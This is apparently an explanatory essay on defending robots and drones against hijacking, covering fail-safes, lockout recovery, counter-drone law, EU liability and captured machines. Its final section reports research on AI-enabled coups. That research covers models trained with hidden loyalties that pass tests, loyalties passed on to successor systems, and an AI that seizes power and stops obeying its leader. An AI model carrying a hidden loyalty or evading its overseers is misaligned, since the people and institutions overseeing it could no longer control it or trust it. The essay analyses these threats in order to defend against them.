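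When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the trusted part ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the speeds that the neural network requested. The rover weaved more but finished the course, because the trusted part slowed it near the walls. Nesti and colleagues concede that doubling the speeds may not count as a proper cyberattack. The result also depends on the isolation between the two parts of the computer, which nobody tried to break.

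Taking over too early is also a problem. The corridor was about two metres wide, so the team used shorter distances at the sides to avoid constant needless stops. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem for a wheeled robot that follows a path. They calculate in advance the states from which each of several trusted controllers can recover the robot, then combine the results to suit the situation as it drives. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, but random faults are easier to survive than an opponent who studies the monitor.

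*CyFence* (2025) recommends a fallback controller that no attacker can reach. The maker can't update that controller remotely either, which is a drawback for a robot whose tasks keep changing. For a robot that works beside people, the paper suggests simply shutting the robot down.

Even a perfect collision monitor would not stop a hijacker from misusing the robot in ways that involve no collision. At 0.3 metres a second the robot needs only 8 centimetres to stop, so the monitor would let a thief drive it up a ramp into a van. The hijacker could also watch through the robot's camera, or leave it standing in a corner and refuse all deliveries.

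### What a robot should do when its link drops

A robot has to decide that its link has failed before it can start a fail-safe. Suppose the operator's station sends ten messages a second and one in ten gets lost at random. If the robot stopped at the first missing message, it would stop about once a second. If it waited for five losses in a row, it would stop needlessly about once every three hours, and if it waited for six, about once every 31 hours. At 1.5 metres a second, it travels another 0.15 metres for each extra message it waits for. Real losses come in bursts, so needless stops would be more common than this.

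Each choice of fail-safe also gives a jammer something to exploit:

| Fail-safe | Where it makes sense | What an attacker may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A delivery robot on a pavement | A stationary robot where a thief is waiting, or an obstacle in the road |
| Land | A small drone over open ground | A drone within reach on the ground |
| Return | A machine with a clear route home | A predictable route, or a wrong destination if the attacker also falsifies its position |
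| Carry on | A drone over a crowd, or a robot halfway across a road | A machine that its operator can't call off |

The best response to a lost link often changes during a journey. A delivery robot that loses its link could stop if it is on the pavement, but continue to the far kerb if it is already crossing the road. Spot's owners can choose to have the robot return, using a function called AutoReturn that Manuals.online's *SPOT User manual* lists for recovering from a lost connection to the controller.

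A drone needs a reliable position to return safely. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that compares its satellite readings with the movement its commands should have produced. If they disagree, it replaces the reported altitude with a prediction from a physical model. This could help against attacks like the one on the Texas helicopter drone, which descended towards the ground because its readings falsely showed it climbing. Wind would gradually make the prediction less accurate, so the method is better for reaching a safe landing place than for a long flight home.

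### Recovering from a lockout

An owner who has lost command of a robot can usually recover it in four steps:

1. Isolate the robot from every network, so that the intruder can't send more commands and a worm can't spread.
2. Stop it with a switch that doesn't depend on its software.
3. Reinstall the software from a trusted source.
4. Replace its keys and passwords.

If the robot is near people, stopping it comes first. Isolation might also set off the link-loss behaviour, which the intruder may have changed.

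Restarting a hijacked robot isn't a substitute for reinstalling its software. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) examines satellites, whose operators can't visit them and depend on resets. The flight software it studied reloads programs and saved data at start-up without independently verifying them, so a restart can bring the intruder's program back. A robot's factory reset may fail for a similar reason, as IOActive's ransomware and BT6's findings on the Go2 showed. The reinstalled copy should come from somewhere the robot could not have altered, and it has to fix the flaw that let the intruder in.

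Replacing the keys comes last because an intruder still in the robot would see the new ones, but the company's server should reject the old keys immediately. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues admit that updating keys and certificates is one of SROS2's weak points, so replacing them is slow for a large fleet.

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) automate part of the recovery in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*. A separate timer, which the intruder can't reach, forces the machine to restart from read-only memory. All outside connections stay off for a short time afterwards, while trusted software calculates how soon an intruder with full control could cause damage and schedules the next restart before then. If there is too little time, a trusted controller first moves the machine to a safer state.

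The restart method has been tested on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system. It suits heating best, because a warehouse warms up slowly. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second towards a wall 3 metres away would hit it in two seconds, probably before its computer had restarted. An intruder can also break in again after each restart, and the method doesn't protect against jammed sensors.

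### A stop button that anyone can press

An emergency stop has to be an exception to the acceptance rule, because a person with a hand caught under a robot can't be expected to enter a password. This means that anyone who wants to disrupt the robot's work can use it too. On the Vision 60, anyone on the internal Wi-Fi could trigger it. Spot's software stop requires regular check-ins from chosen devices and turns off motor power if one doesn't arrive, so a jammer can stop the robot without sending any command. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, owners have been able to run Spot without this service since version 3.3 of the software, which removes both the protection and the jammer's opportunity to exploit it.

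A sensible compromise is to let anyone stop a robot but only the operator restart it. Restarting robots remotely takes less staff time than visiting them. Suppose passers-by press the stop buttons on a delivery fleet 30 times a day for fun. If a worker has to visit the robot each time, at 40 minutes a visit, the restarts take 20 hours of work a day. If a remote driver can check the camera and restart the robot in two minutes, they take one hour. But the camera may not show a trapped hand, and someone who has hijacked the remote link could also restart the robot. If a robot detects contact when somebody presses the button, it should stay stopped until a worker visits.

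Someone pressing a physical button can stop only the robot in front of them, whereas a command from the company's server could stop the whole fleet, including robots that are crossing roads. The server's stop command should therefore need a signature, like any other command, and a robot that is crossing a road should finish crossing before it obeys.

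## Who has the right to command a robot

A digital signature can prove that an order came from a company's server, but not that the company had the right to give it. That right depends on the law, which sometimes gives authority to a person whose commands the robot is designed to refuse. For example, a police officer may be legally entitled to take over a drone that is programmed to block the officer as an intruder.

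### When officials may take over a drone

American law describes the government's power to take over a drone in much the same terms as a hijacking. In the version printed by the legal research site Counsel Stack before the latest amendment, section 124n of title 6 of the US Code lets the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice "seize or exercise control" of a threatening drone. They may also intercept its signals, jam its link, confiscate it or destroy it with reasonable force.

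The section exempts them from the laws against aircraft piracy, aircraft sabotage, computer hacking, satellite interference and wiretapping. Those laws had long limited what police could do about drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026). The laws still apply to everyone else, so a homeowner who takes over a drone above the garden may be committing a crime even if the pilot was also breaking the law.

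Congress created the power in 2018 for four years and has extended it several times. The latest extension is in the SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. The two departments now have the power until 30 September 2031 and may use it to enforce the law or protect the public. Previously, they could use it only to protect certain facilities and events. The Departments of Defense and Energy also have powers against drones, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

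The act also extended the power to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison authorities. Theirs ends on 31 December 2031, according to AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, an alert from an association of airport executives. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) sets out the conditions in an interim rule of July 2026:

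- The officer must complete a two-week residential course, or a shorter one for prisons. Contractors are not eligible.
- The equipment must be on an approved list.
- A senior official must sign a plan for the operation, and the agency must notify the federal authorities in advance.
- The officer must conclude that there is a credible threat, and the response must be proportionate to it.
- The agency must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within five minutes of switching the equipment on.
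- It must report any seizure within 48 hours, including unintended consequences.

Officers may not use the power solely to interfere with people exercising their rights to free speech and assembly. An officer who takes only the free online course may track a drone and warn its operator but not take control of it.

Few local officers could use the power when the rule took effect. By 1 July 2026, the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 police agencies, of roughly 18,000 nationwide. Federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around World Cup venues by 20 June. In October, 29 governors asked for more training places (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). In November, the Department of Transportation announced a joint process for evaluating equipment that can disable or take control of drones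 (Newsweek, 2026, *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats*).

Officers who take over a drone by radio also depend on weaknesses in its security. If the drone authenticates every command, it will reject an officer's commands as well as a criminal's. The officer can still jam it or shoot it down, but may not be able to land it gently away from a crowd. Manufacturers could give the police a special key, but anyone who stole it could hijack every drone that accepted it, a serious danger already demonstrated by Unitree's shared Bluetooth key.

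Section 124n covers only unmanned aircraft, so an officer who wants to take over a runaway delivery robot needs another legal basis, such as the owner's consent.

In Britain, the Police Act 1997 lets police, prison services and a few other bodies use approved equipment against drones. Military staff generally have to call the police, even to protect their own bases. Reported drone incidents near British defence sites rose from 126 in 2024 to 266 in 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a proposed power that would let defence personnel interfere with any "uncrewed device", including machines on land and under water, that threatens a defence site or defence property.

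Under the British bill, an officer equal in rank to a chief constable would authorise the use of equipment in writing, for up to 12 months. In urgent cases, a less senior person could authorise it orally for 72 hours. Someone responsible for the site would also have to be satisfied that each use was necessary and proportionate. The American government may keep a drone that its federal departments seize, whereas British personnel would have to return it to its owner or another appropriate person, or hand it to the police. The bill was still before the House of Lords on 21 October 2026, according to Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill*.

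### What a maker can still do after the sale

After a sale, a robot's maker can often update the robot, connect to it remotely and collect data from it. The buyer may have agreed to some of this in the contract without knowing how much the contract allows.

In the United States, the dispute over the control manufacturers keep over robots they have sold centres on Chinese companies, especially Unitree. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. A web interface that didn't authenticate its users could let outsiders locate the robots and watch their cameras. If the owner had kept the default password, an outsider could take full control.

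Researchers also reported that the G1 humanoid sent data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator's knowledge. The contents of the data are less certain, because Recorded Future states in one place that the robot transmitted audio and video, but in another only that the data potentially included them. A continuous recording from inside a weapons factory would be much more serious than periodic battery readings.

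Unitree replied in 2025 that the Go1 problem was a security vulnerability in a discontinued product. It said that intruders had obtained the management key for another company's connection service, and that it had since shut the service down. This reasonably explains how strangers got in, but not why buyers hadn't been told about the service. Recorded Future concludes that the risk to the owner is much the same whether one calls the service a backdoor or a design failure.

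The concern is that the Chinese government could order a company to help it take control of a robot in the United States, though none of this shows that it has done so. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that can update a robot has the technical means to comply. Recorded Future sells security services, so it benefits from customers' alarm, but the argument doesn't depend on its account of the flaws, because even a maker with flawless security would have the same power over its robots.

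The United States has restricted drones more than ground robots. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and their key parts to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. With some exemptions, new models on the list can't get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States. Owners may keep using models that were already approved. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes further limits that the FCC was preparing in July 2026. DJI, the largest drone maker, objected that officials had not published the evidence behind the decision, and said it had asked for a security audit.

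Recorded Future reports that politicians have been pushing to have Unitree, which makes ground robots, named a federal supply-chain risk. In March 2026 the Senate was considering a limited ban on federal purchases of Chinese robots. Poland, by contrast, bans cars that carry many sensors from military sites. This still lets ordinary people buy the cars, and it makes sense if the main danger is what a machine's sensors can pick up.

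A ban based on the maker's country addresses pressure from that country's government, but not careless security. SharkNinja is American, and one of its certificates could have given a stranger command of vacuums across a whole region. A foreign government may be the greater danger to a weapons factory, but a family with a robot vacuum has more reason to worry about careless security.

Buyers can keep a robot on a separate network and block its connections to the maker, but this also blocks security updates. A better design would require both the maker and the owner to sign each update, so that the maker could no longer change the robot alone. However, some owners would neglect to sign, and their robots would keep the flaws they were sold with.

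### Who pays when a hijacked robot injures someone

The European Union expects makers to keep enough control to repair their products, and holds them responsible if they neglect to. Three laws matter most for a hijacked robot, and they take effect at different times:

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, protection of safety software against tampering, and a record of changes to it | From 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive |
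| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | A first warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, and a fuller one within 72 hours | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, security | Secure default settings, protection from unauthorised access, and security updates, normally for at least five years | To products placed on the market from 11 December 2027 |
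| New Product Liability Directive | Compensation for people whom a defective product injures, including one with defective software | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws |

Suppose a maker places a delivery robot on the EU market in March 2027, and a grocery company buys it. In May 2028 a stranger connects through the robot's setup port, which requires no authentication, and drives the robot into a pedestrian, breaking the pedestrian's leg.

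The stranger is liable, but the police may never find them. Under the new directive, the pedestrian can claim from the maker without showing that it was careless. She has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. The court must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when judging whether the robot was defective. If the open port breached the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attacks, the court must presume a defect unless the maker proves otherwise.

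Under the directive, a maker remains fully liable when a defect and someone else's act together cause the harm, so it can't reduce the pedestrian's compensation just because a criminal drove the robot. The maker may try to recover the money from the criminal later, but the pedestrian doesn't have to wait for that.

If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer. This matters because many of these robots come from China, and a court order against a company there might be hard to enforce.

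The maker could argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time. That would be hard to maintain if the flaw was missing authentication, which IOActive was criticising in robots in 2017. The maker could also argue that the flaw appeared only after the sale, but this defence fails if the flaw came from an update, or from the lack of one needed for safety, while the maker could still supply it. The directive counts the ability to supply updates as part of the manufacturer's control, so the link that worries American politicians also extends the maker's liability.

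The case is harder if the maker released a fix in February 2028 and the grocery company never installed it. Under the directive's introductory text, a maker is not liable for a missing update that the owner failed to install. But the robot already had the open port when the maker sold it, so the pedestrian could probably still rely on that defect. She could also sue the grocery company for negligence under national law. A court could reduce her compensation if she was careless herself, but not because the company was.

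An owner who alters a robot may take on the maker's duties. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it back into use counts as its manufacturer. A company that gained root access to close the port itself would probably not be substantially modifying the robot, since it would be making it safer. If the company also replaced the walking or steering software, that might count as a substantial modification.

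Such a claim will often depend on the evidence. If the robot keeps the record of software changes that the Machinery Regulation requires, that record may show tampering, though an intruder who only sent driving commands might leave no trace in it. A court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses.

Which rules apply depends heavily on when the robot reached the market. If the same robot had reached the market in November 2026, the pedestrian would have to rely on a 1985 directive that has no express rules on software updates or cybersecurity. If it reached the market in January 2028, the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements would apply too. The Act's reporting duty also covers older products, but only when the maker learns that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw. That duty would not have made SharkNinja act faster, because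 there was no public evidence that anyone had used its flaw against customers.

### Captured machines under the law of war

In an armed conflict, a state may take its enemy's military equipment as booty without owing compensation. The equipment becomes the property of the capturing state, rather than the soldier who picked it up, as soon as the state's forces have secured it. Ukraine therefore owns the Russian drones its troops recover, and may study, repair or fly them.

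Privately owned machines have more protection. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupying army may seize private means of transport and communication, but must return them and settle compensation when peace comes. A delivery company's robots would probably fall under this rule if an occupying army used them to carry supplies.

Only people can be prisoners of war, so a captured robot can't be one. The Third Geneva Convention lets prisoners keep their personal belongings except "arms, horses, military equipment and military documents". Horses have minds and may be loyal to their riders, but the treaty lists them with the equipment. A captured robot like the T-800 would belong on the same list, and nobody would need its consent to take it.

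The captor must still follow the rules on using the machine. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids member states to use enemy emblems, insignia or uniforms in an attack or to protect their own operations. A soldier who repairs an enemy drone should therefore remove its markings before flying it on a mission. The drone may still lawfully deceive enemy lookouts by its shape, because the shape is not an emblem.

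Unlike capturing a drone, taking control of it by radio probably doesn't change who owns it while it is still in the air, because the law of booty developed for things that soldiers could hold. Responsibility can pass before ownership does. An army that takes over an armed drone and flies it into a block of flats has carried out that attack. An army that only diverts a drone with false position signals has less choice over where it comes down, but must still take care to spare civilians.

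Booty also requires an armed conflict. The United States and Iran were not at war in 2011, when Iran acquired the RQ-170 surveillance drone, so Iran could not easily claim it as booty. Its better argument for keeping the drone was that the aircraft had entered Iranian airspace without permission.

### A robot army that obeys one person

These rules assume that an army's own commanders have authority over its machines, but those commanders may abuse it. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed other people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament.

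Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They expect robots and other AI systems to become able to replace soldiers and officials. A head of state could then procure a force of machines openly loyal to him and use it against the parliament or the courts. Nobody would have to hijack the machines, because every order would be authentic and fresh and would come from the highest authorised commander.

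The loyalty could also be secret. A senior person at an AI company could train a model to serve their own interests while behaving normally in tests, and the army could then install it in its robots. This is a backdoor like the one Al Nahian and colleagues hid in household planners, which still passed ordinary tests. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems that help build their successors could pass a secret loyalty on to them. They also warn that a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or break into other forces' systems.

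The number of people involved normally protects a country. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that exposes the plot. If they decided independently, the chance that none of them did so would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

Real soldiers influence one another, so the true figure would be higher. But if one of 1,000 robots with the same software obeys, the others probably will too. This uniformity could protect the country if the software reliably refused unlawful orders, because no robot would join the plot out of fear or ambition.

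One objection is that robots are far from able to replace an army. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines, which Recorded Future describes as the first such assault of the war. But taking one position is much easier than governing a country, and robots still need people to repair, charge and supply them, who could refuse. This is a good argument about present machines, but it weakens as AI takes over more of the supporting work, and a coup may require holding only a few buildings for a few days.

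Software also probably cannot recognise an unlawful order. In a constitutional crisis, two people may each claim to be the lawful commander, and judges may need weeks to decide between them. Asimov's Second Law would not help, since both claimants are human. If robots refused orders whenever their legality was uncertain, an enemy could use a forged court ruling to halt an army mid-battle.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* disputes the idea that a human coup would at least leave a person, not an AI, in charge. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it a great deal and would have few people available to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it would then be well placed to keep the power for itself. The leader would have nominal authority over the robots but could find that they no longer obeyed.

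Davidson and colleagues propose that developers give AI systems firm rules against helping with a coup, enforce those rules even against their own executives, and let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is a useful second defence because an audit may miss a well-hidden loyalty, as the tests of the household planners suggest.

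Using several suppliers has a cost, however. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having built in a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that the whole force is compromised. With three, the chance that all of them are compromised falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is rises to

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Having three suppliers is safer only if any two suppliers' robots could stop a coup by the third's. A government would have to distribute the robots so that this is possible, and not give one supplier's robots sole charge of the capital.

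A government could also require several signatures before armed robots act inside the country. For example, an order might need signatures from three of five office-holders drawn from the army, the government, parliament and the courts. Neither a president acting alone nor a thief with one stolen key could then command the robots. But an enemy who killed or cut off three of the five would leave the country unable to use the robots to defend itself. The government would therefore need a way to replace missing signatories quickly, and it would have to protect that procedure from anyone planning a coup.
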